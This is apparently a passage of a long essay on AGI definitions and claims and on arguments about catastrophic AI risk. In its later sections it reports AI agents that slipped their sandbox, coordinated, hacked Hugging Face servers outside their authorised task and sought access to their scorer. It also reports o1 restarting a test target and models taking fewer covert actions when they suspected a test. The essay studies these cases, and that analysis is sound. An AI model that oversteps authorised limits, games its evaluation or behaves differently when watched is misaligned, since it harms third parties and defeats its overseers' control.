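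A full score is also harder to reach than the definition suggests, because it requires mastery of everything tested, including calculus and keeping a musical beat. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus or can't clap in time, so they would score below 100%, although few people would doubt that they have general intelligence.

### When AGI was a term in a contract

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on the definition of AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI" technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's later technology. OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and according to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly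 worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

A 2023 agreement set a financial test for AGI, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than intelligence but has little to do with it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A brilliant AI would also fail the test if competitors kept its price down.

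In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end the companies' revenue sharing. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. Microsoft had already protected most of what it cared about, since its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even after AGI. The announcement didn't explain how the panel would recognise AGI.

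The clause lasted six more months. Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison infers from that phrase that the clause no longer exists, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel and the duty to announce AGI are gone too. Under the earlier agreement, OpenAI would have had a financial motive to say that AGI was here, but when its president said so in September, no payment to Microsoft depended on it.

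### Claims that AGI has arrived

The first prominent claims date from 2023. Researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, meaning an early and incomplete version. That autumn, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in an essay that the leading language models already were AGI. Those models could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples.

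Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics, which is evidence against his view. He replies that language models, unlike people, do not cleanly separate linguistic and reasoning abilities. Morris and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model that attempts everything but is often wrong has breadth without enough performance, so they rated the chatbots of 2023 as only "Emerging".

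By 2026, the models were much harder to dismiss on those grounds. In February, *Nature* published a Comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, all professors at the University of California San Diego. According to Johnson's report for the university, they begin by arguing that an AI can have general intelligence without being perfect or able to do every cognitive task, since no person meets those standards. It also doesn't have to resemble a human mind or surpass one. They argue that it doesn't need a body either, and give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

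Chen and his co-authors then grade the evidence in three tiers, as we might grade evidence about a person. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any people achieve. They conclude that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models.

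Under a strong definition, an AI is general only if it matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the models tested in 2025 did not meet this standard.

Henry Molaison, known for decades as the patient H.M., could form almost no new lasting memories after a brain operation in 1953, but he still scored above average on IQ tests. On Hendrycks's list he would lose most of the points for memory storage. It would be strange to say he had lost his general intelligence, which supports Chen. But Molaison couldn't live independently after the operation, and nobody would have hired him for a job he had to learn over several weeks. Anyone who wants to know whether an AI could replace an employee therefore has good reason to prefer Hendrycks's list.

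Neither Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nor Huang gave an argument of this kind in September. At Astra's launch, Brockman welcomed "the AGI era", and he added in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold, as Mondaq notes with approval. Earlier in the year he had said he was "70 to 80% there". According to R&D World, he expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task on a computer.

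Huang had also said earlier, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, that AGI had been achieved. He took AGI to mean an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He then said that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. He complained that Huang had given no evidence or definitions, and called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. Ben Goertzel tried Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do, and that it still lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn more from far less reading. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning.

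The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but such failures would disqualify Astra only under definitions that require every human ability, and OpenAI's charter and the levels require only most of them.

### Astra against each definition

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) assesses Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. It points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or test, and that none is generally accepted. For several of the tests, there is either no evidence or only evidence from earlier GPT models.

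| Definition or test | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Untested | OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, but neither covers most paid work |
| Levels: Emerging AGI | Met | ChatGPT was already at this level in 2023 |
| Levels: Competent AGI | Untested | There is no agreed set of tasks |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Untested | The published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
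| $100 billion in profits | Untested | No public estimate of Astra's capacity for profit; the test has lapsed |
| Expert panel | Untested | The companies dropped the panel before Astra's release |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Met | Astra has the same breadth as the models of 2023 and performs far better |
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Met | They consider that earlier models had reached the first two tiers |
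| Turing's imitation game | Untested | AGI Society cites results from earlier GPT models only |
| Bach's compact learner | Not met | Bach considers that today's systems read and compute far too much |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Untested | The judges have not ruled, and the deadline is the end of 2027 |

Astra meets only definitions that older models had already met. Nobody has tested it against the definitions that would make its release a turning point. Brockman and Huang may be right that AGI exists, but they haven't given a reason to date its arrival to September 2026.

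Some of these gaps could be closed quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their tasks so that anyone could grade a model by hand, yet *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used their original scores in November. Testing a model against the charter would take much longer, because a fair test would need samples of work from hundreds of occupations and skilled people doing the same work for comparison.

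### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The most concrete proposal is a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. Both accept that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

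The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same with a new novel, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
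6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from talking to a non-expert.
7. Write fiction and non-fiction books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

A panel of judges will decide, and may allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. The systems may be adapted to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

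Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two take the skill of an expert, and four push the most talented people to their limits. An AI that could do everything expected of adults and experts would complete only six tasks, and Brundage would lose the bet. It would also need to complete two of the hardest tasks, which are presumably the last four on the list. The proofs could be one of these, but the other would have to be a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. Passing the test would show that an AI is at least as general as people, but failing would not show that it lacks general intelligence, since nearly everyone alive would fail too.

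Astra has a good claim to the fourth task, given its results on ARC Prize's games, though these are simpler than most commercial video games. The September mathematics results bear on the ninth and tenth tasks. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had put the proof into a form a computer could verify. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, it might count towards the ninth task, but AGI Society rightly notes that Astra didn't discover it. Converting one proof isn't enough for the tenth task, because a clarification to the bet suggests testing 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all of them.

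Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. The bet runs until the end of 2027.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Forrester, a research firm that accepts that AGI has arrived, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus was one of the thirty-odd researchers who signed *A Definition of AGI*, but Forrester objects that he answered Huang's claim with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, and that some of these sound more like superintelligence. The point about superintelligence is fair, but the accusation of moving the goalposts is not, because Marcus and Brundage published the tasks ten months before the definition appeared, and Marcus had taken them from his own proposals of 2023 and 2024. If anything, the bet made one part of his standard easier, since he had earlier asked for a machine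 that could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and the bet left out everything physical.

Critics as a group have raised the standard. Musser describes how AI researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after each success, first at chess and Go and then with chatbots. The Turing test was set aside in the same way. Some of this was reasonable, because a test can turn out to measure something other than intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended signals. Ideas of intelligence also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Before encyclopedias and the internet, people admired those who remembered many facts, and now they place more value on reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

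The companies, by contrast, have lowered the bar, which makes AGI easier to announce. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2026, Brockman was talking about tasks on a computer, and Huang about an app that soon "kind of dies away". In Astra's case, there is better evidence that the bar was lowered than that anyone raised it, because critics can cite definitions published before its release, including OpenAI's own.

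Some researchers would rather abandon the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from an intelligence as flexible and reliable as a person's to one that beats the smartest people at every cognitive skill. An announcement of AGI that could mean either conveys very little. Marcus doubts that AGI is the right goal at present, and his favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules. The term can be useful despite being vague. "Adult" is vague too, and societies manage by fixing an age for each purpose. Hendrycks's list and the ten tasks similarly set fixed criteria, so a company that used either to claim it had built AGI could be shown to be wrong.

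### What depends on the word

Since April 2026, nothing important between OpenAI and Microsoft has depended on whether AGI has been reached, and the term's main financial use is now to persuade investors. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, Marcus called spending on the premise that AGI is close "literally a trillion dollar bet". Huang sells the chips that this money buys, and TechSpot (2026) remarked that both his declarations sounded like attempts to sell more of them. OpenAI also benefits if investors think it has reached its founding goal. The claim could still be true, but these interests are a good reason to ask for a definition of AGI before believing it.

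Regulators can mostly do without the term "AGI". The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models and presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which a developer can calculate. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise give separate names to an AI that could engineer a pandemic and to one that could carry out cyberattacks on power grids, because either might arrive before AGI. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, without having to settle whether Astra was general. A law that applied only after AGI would have delayed that decision until the question was settled.

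It is harder to tell how much the word itself frightens people. Mondaq's columnist, who runs a company and studies AGI, bought tinned food and a survival radio in the week after Astra's launch, though mostly in case of a power cut. The mathematics announcement came out that same week, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned and Dario Amodei warned about swarms of rogue agents, so the alarm should not be attributed to Brockman and Huang alone. The columnist's explanation is that people treat reasoning, acting in the world, being conscious and having moral values as one thing. Someone who hears that AGI has arrived may assume it has all four, but the evidence for Astra concerns only reasoning and, less firmly, acting in the world.

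## Whether the danger depends on intelligence

People who treat reasoning, consciousness and moral values as one thing may find the word "AGI" alarming, but the same habit can also reassure them. If a language model doesn't really think, they suppose, it can't do much harm. The inference is short:

1. Present AI systems are not really intelligent.
2. Only something really intelligent could be a grave danger.
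3. So present AI systems are not a grave danger.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Most of the public argument is about the first premise, but the second, which usually goes unstated, is weaker.

### Searle on malicious machines

John Searle, who devised the Chinese Room, came closest to defending the second premise. In October 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the central passage. Searle argued that a malicious superintelligence would need a real motive, which requires consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. He concluded that computers rising up by themselves were "not a real danger".

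*Searle vs Bostrom*, an online discussion from 2022, includes the philosopher David Chalmers's reply that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent. Searle had considered this kind of reply. He agreed that nobody needs to care whether a computer that flies a plane is conscious, but he thought malice was different, because only real malice could make a machine turn on us.

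But Bostrom's scenario doesn't require malice. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said his concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means how well a decision serves the goal people have specified. He explained that a system that adjusts *n* quantities to improve a result that depends on only *k* of them will often push the rest to extremes. For example, if a haulage firm asks for the timetable with the fastest deliveries and the lowest fuel bill but forgets to mention the drivers' sleep, the best timetable by that measure may leave them no time to sleep.

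A small change would make Searle's room dangerous. Suppose the symbols that come in describe a hospital's computer network, and the symbols the man passes out are commands that somebody types into it, though he doesn't know this. If the rule book is good enough, the commands find a flaw and lock the patients' records. The man understands nothing and, if Searle is right, neither does the room, but the doctors still can't read the records. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that spread between computers and locked their files, disrupted hospitals across England in much this way, and nobody thinks it understood what it was doing.

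Searle could answer that conscious people wrote WannaCry. He accepted that a conscious mind might program robots to kill everyone in sight, and denied only that machines would set out to do so themselves. His argument is therefore largely about who is to blame, and it doesn't make the attack less harmful to the hospital.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a harder case for him, because nobody wrote out their steps in advance. Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told her, blaming leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them. He may well be right that better engineering would have prevented the break-in. But Russell was worried about machines that do what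 people literally asked for, with results they didn't want.

### Understanding and capability

The inference sounds plausible because "intelligent" can mean two things. One is having understanding, which Searle argued computers lack. The other is the ability to reach goals in many different settings, which is roughly how Legg and Hutter defined intelligence.

| Meaning of "intelligent" | "Present systems are not intelligent" | "Only the intelligent are gravely dangerous" |
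|---|---|---|
| Understands | Possibly true | False |
| Can reach many kinds of goal | Increasingly doubtful | Roughly true of dangers that take skill |

LeCun relies on the second meaning. Alliancy reports that in a talk in Paris on 16 September 2026, he questioned whether language models could endanger humanity at all, since their capabilities are so limited. This is a better argument than Searle's, because a takeover would require the ability to plan. But it depends on evidence about what the systems can do, and the answer may differ from one danger to another, since locking a hospital's records takes far less skill than taking over the world.

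A lack of capability can also be dangerous. In January, LeCun asked how an agent could plan a sequence of actions if it couldn't predict their consequences. The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated* reports that he considers the rush to build agents on language models a recipe for disaster. If he is right about these agents' limits, companies have a good reason not to trust them with passwords.

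### High ability, any goal

Capability would be less worrying if good intentions always came with it. Bostrom argued in 2012 that they need not. His orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" here means that one can vary without the other. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to a high score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program uses the same search to find ways to lose.

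The thesis is only about what is possible. The full case for catastrophe also needs premises about which goals training is likely to produce and what a capable system would do to achieve them.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument from superintelligence to extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence is about general intelligence, an ability like ours but greater, while the claim that it could have any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think the argument fails if either sense is used throughout. A generally intelligent being could reflect on its goals and reject them, just as a person brought up to count grains of sand might decide that this was pointless and stop. A superhuman Go program has instrumental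 intelligence, but it isn't a threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the standard of its present one, so it chooses whichever leads to more paperclips, which nearly always means keeping its present goal. It would switch only in odd circumstances, for instance if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and promised 10¹⁷ of them if it did.

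This argument works if the AI has a single final goal and judges everything by it. People don't seem to think that way, and language models may not either, since they learn from human writing, which is full of people changing their minds. On the other hand, the Go example is out of date, because agents now apply the same general skills to mathematics, games and other people's computers.

Häggström leaves open whether there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants. If there are, a superintelligence would presumably discover them, but it would also have to care about them to act on them. Knowing that something is wrong doesn't always stop people from doing it. Orthogonality is therefore a good reason not to count on cleverer machines being kinder, but not in itself a reason to expect them to be hostile.

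### Four positions

People can doubt AI's abilities, its dangers, both or neither, and each of these four positions has at least one prominent defender. Journalists often sort the experts into only two camps, which makes doubts about ability and doubts about danger look like a single opinion. In May 2026 Mint put LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng in a camp that thinks human-like intelligence is far off and fears of mass job losses are overstated. It put Hinton, Amodei and Altman in the other, which expects AGI within a couple of years.

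| | General AI is a grave danger | General AI is not a grave danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Present systems are intelligent** | Geoffrey Hinton | Blaise Agüera y Arcas |
| **Present systems are not intelligent, or only in patches** | Yoshua Bengio | Yann LeCun |

Hinton said in a *60 Minutes* interview in October 2023 that AI systems understand and are intelligent, and his estimate of a 10 to 20% risk of extinction places him on the left. Agüera y Arcas still considered language models general in 2026. His best-known statement on danger is *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), in which he and three co-authors argued that AI depends on people for its hardware and electricity, which makes mutual dependence more likely than conquest. He may have changed his mind since.

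Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement, and in February 2026 he predicted systems that would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways" and dangerous in the wrong hands. He fits his cell only loosely, because he also thinks the systems are very good at many complex tasks. LeCun fits his cell best. He told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he doesn't believe language models will lead to human-like intelligence.

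Emily Bender would fall in the same cell as LeCun, though they agree on little else. LeCun is trying to build a more intelligent machine, whereas Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to chess programs, transcription software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. She would probably decline to say how dangerous general AI is, because she regards it as fiction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists many other questions that divide people, such as whether intelligence can be quantified and whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic. Two questions are enough to show that someone can doubt that AI is intelligent without doubting that it is dangerous, but they don't capture everything Bender believes.

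### Dangerous because people trust it

For Bender and Timnit Gebru, the lack of intelligence is part of the danger. Their argument runs in the opposite direction to the reassuring one:

1. A language model has no grasp of whether its output is true.
2. Its output reads as if it came from someone who does.
3. People give it the trust they would give such a person.
4. So they rely on it where they shouldn't.

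Bender explains the second and third steps by how people read. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that readers automatically ask what the author believed and was trying to convey, even when the text has no author. The stochastic parrots paper had already warned that fluent text could lead people to see a mind behind it. Companies encourage this. Her examples in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) are chatbots that call themselves "I" and show the moving dots that normally mean someone is typing. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie add that words such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating" promote misplaced trust and hide the responsibility of the people who build the systems.

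New York lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Better models can make this problem worse if people stop checking their answers. Suppose a system gets one answer in ten wrong, and its users check every answer and catch 99% of the errors. In 1,000 answers, one error gets through. If an improved version gets only one answer in 200 wrong but its users stop checking, five errors get through.

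Bender's argument is weaker when she infers that AI poses no catastrophic danger because it has no mind. She told El Español that warnings of doom and promises of utopia rest on the same fiction, that companies have built all-powerful machines or soon will. Gebru was blunter in November 2026, when she told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that "magical machine gods don't exist". She thinks the story serves those who want to control the technology, but that claim needs its own evidence. Software can lock a hospital's records without a mind or godlike power. To rule out worse harm, Bender and Gebru would have to show that AI systems can't become capable enough to cause it, and showing that they lack minds wouldn't be enough.

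### Bengio on the "AGI moment"

At the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, Bengio said that the idea of an "AGI moment" loses its meaning if AI's abilities stay jagged, strong in some areas and weak in others. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio concluded AI may already have dangerous capabilities, so scientists should evaluate those directly rather than wait for AGI.

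The argument depends on how people define AGI. By Hendrycks's list of ten abilities, a system qualifies only when its weakest ability is good enough. A successor to GPT-5 that still couldn't store new memories would not be AGI, however good it became at finding flaws in software, but its poor memory would hardly matter to a criminal using it to find those flaws. The safety report that Bengio presented at the summit describes a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

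Bengio's argument is strongest for misuse, because a human accomplice can make up for whatever the system lacks. It is weaker for a takeover by the AI itself, which might need memory, long-range planning and persuasion together. A serious weakness in any one of these could hold the system back for years, unless its developers or other software compensated for it.

### From intelligence to power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their prehistoric ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it with electricity and the internet.

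A system can have power or capability without the other. A model that could run a bank but has no access to one has capability without power. A faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital had power with little capability. It understood nothing, but it was connected to the stock market, and in August 2012 it lost the firm about $440 million in 45 minutes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI systems by limiting what they can access, monitoring them and giving them more responsibility only gradually. They doubt that anyone would put a paperclip maximiser in charge of anything important, because a system that stole paperclips when sent to fetch some would fail long before anyone gave it a factory to run. Their argument assumes that such faults show up in small tasks and that competition doesn't rush companies into ignoring them.

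Others who dislike talk of superintelligence also focus on people and institutions. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who studies AI as an economic and social phenomenon, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). Bender told El Español that laws should regulate companies rather than an imaginary thinking machine. A regulator can follow this advice without deciding whether a model understands anything, by asking what the model has access to and who is responsible for any damage it causes.

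The break-in at Hugging Face supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point and counts against them on another. The danger came from what the agents could reach, regardless of what they understood. But OpenAI had meant to confine them and failed. An agent that is good at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody gave it, so a limit on its power works only as long as the agent can't get around it.

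## The case that general AI would be unsafe

People who expect general AI to end in catastrophe think that increasingly capable systems will keep getting past the limits people set, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, until one failure is too large to undo. Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell developed the argument in the 2010s. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke it into steps and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth.

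These versions differ in detail, but they share five premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that plan and act better than people.
2. These systems will pursue goals.
3. Training will not reliably give them the goals their developers intend.
4. Most goals are easier to reach with more power and without being switched off.
5. People will not correct the systems in time.

The conclusion is that AI systems will permanently take control of the future from humanity. It follows only if the premises hold in a strong form. If a system had slightly wrong goals and slightly too much access, and somebody stopped it after a week, it would be only a nuisance. The argument is separate from the fear of misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of AI to make biological weapons, for example, as a different route to extinction,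 one that doesn't require a system with goals of its own.

### Will companies build such systems?

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. That model includes a fairly accurate picture of what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

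Apart from whether planning systems are possible, the main doubt is whether anyone needs them. People could make the plans and a collection of specialised tools might do the same work. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build planning systems, and this possibility accounted for most of it. But companies can have an incentive to build in a dangerous property even if nobody wants it. Carlsmith's example is that if people will buy tables, and flammable ones are the only kind or the most efficient to make, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. By 2026 companies were selling agents because customers wanted whole tasks done, which requires planning.

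Many versions of the argument add that AI would quickly improve itself until it far surpassed people, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Carlsmith's version doesn't depend on such rapid improvement, though slower progress would give people more time to notice mistakes.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example of what agents can plan. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages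 and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The attacking agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

One agent coordinated much of the earlier work by sending hundreds of assignments to others. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even with much more time. The group also wasted a lot of effort, as agents came into conflict over shared resources and made confident predictions that turned out wrong. In the period METR studied, they never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. They could plan well enough to break into a company, but they were still far from being able to outplan the best people.

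### Do models have goals?

Many critics doubt that a language model has goals at all, because it will argue for vegetarianism in one conversation and against it in the next. Arguments for catastrophe often assume an agent that has fixed goals and chooses whatever best achieves them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions the related concern that this may describe real AI systems poorly.

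Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their argument only requires a goal to be a pattern in behaviour. A chess program reliably blocks threats and finds another way to win when its opponent closes one off, even though it feels nothing about winning. They expect training on hard tasks to produce the same pattern, because attempts that get round obstacles succeed more often than attempts that stop at them. One of their examples is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1. Because of a mistake by the testers, the target that o1 was supposed to break into was not running. The model found a way to start it and obtained the answer without solving the task as intended.

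The agents of July 2026 were similarly persistent, and many worked for days on ways to pass. METR used an AI system to sort the reasons written down by 100 of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. For 97 of them, the reasons included learning about or gaining access to the automated scorer that would mark their work. This was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check the sorting carefully, so the percentages are rough.

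But the agents also took up new aims quickly. Many joined a project within minutes of discovering the others, and 21 of the 100 gave helping their peers as a reason. This weakens the objection about stable goals but doesn't remove it. An agent with no lasting goals can evidently pick up a goal from its surroundings and pursue it for days, which is long enough for a break-in. To take over permanently, AI systems would have to keep their aims for years and share them across many copies, and no incident so far has shown that.

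### Does training produce the intended goals?

In Russell's most extreme example of a machine that does what people literally ask for, people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone alive several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs.

Researchers have found small versions of this in real systems. In reward misspecification, the developer rewards the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded according to how few dry tomatoes it could see, and that learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns to pursue something that coincided with it in training. An agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in an environment with plenty of keys.

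Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could predict what a much more capable system would want. They draw an analogy with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and so gave humans a taste for sweetness. Humans later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. The analogy is imperfect because evolution had no plan and could not inspect its results. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI.

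Thorstad objects that known failures like these are too mild to suggest a catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not worrying. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it. Many of the known failures also come from very simple systems, while language models usually understand what people mean. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the cancer task and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

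The July incident counts against this reply, because the agents often recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A model's answer to a question about ethics is therefore weak evidence of what it will do during a long task.

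Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it regarded as manipulating a person. A third held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using credentials it had no right to. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did, but they support Thorstad on the question of degree, because ignoring the limits of a test is far less extreme than accepting the disempowerment of humanity.

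A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggests that training can reduce bad behaviour but that the improvement is hard to measure. It tracked how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. In situations designed to tempt it, OpenAI's o3 did this about 13% of the time. After OpenAI trained the model to read and reason about written rules against such behaviour, the rate fell to 0.4%. But models sometimes wrote that they were probably being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they believed this. Part of the fall may therefore come from better recognition of tests, in which case the model may take covert actions more often in real use than in tests.

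### Wrong goals, careless set-up or a badly stated task?

An incident supports the premise about training only if the system had the wrong goals. The incident may instead have happened because the people who ran the test stated the task badly or failed to secure the system.

METR's evidence from August does not support Yann LeCun's view that such agents do exactly what people ask of them, although the view fits earlier reports. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were just completing a task and had not been knowingly hacking Hugging Face. But the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The task itself was faulty, however. The test's designers estimate that some 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken through that flaw. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, though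 they could have reported that they had failed.

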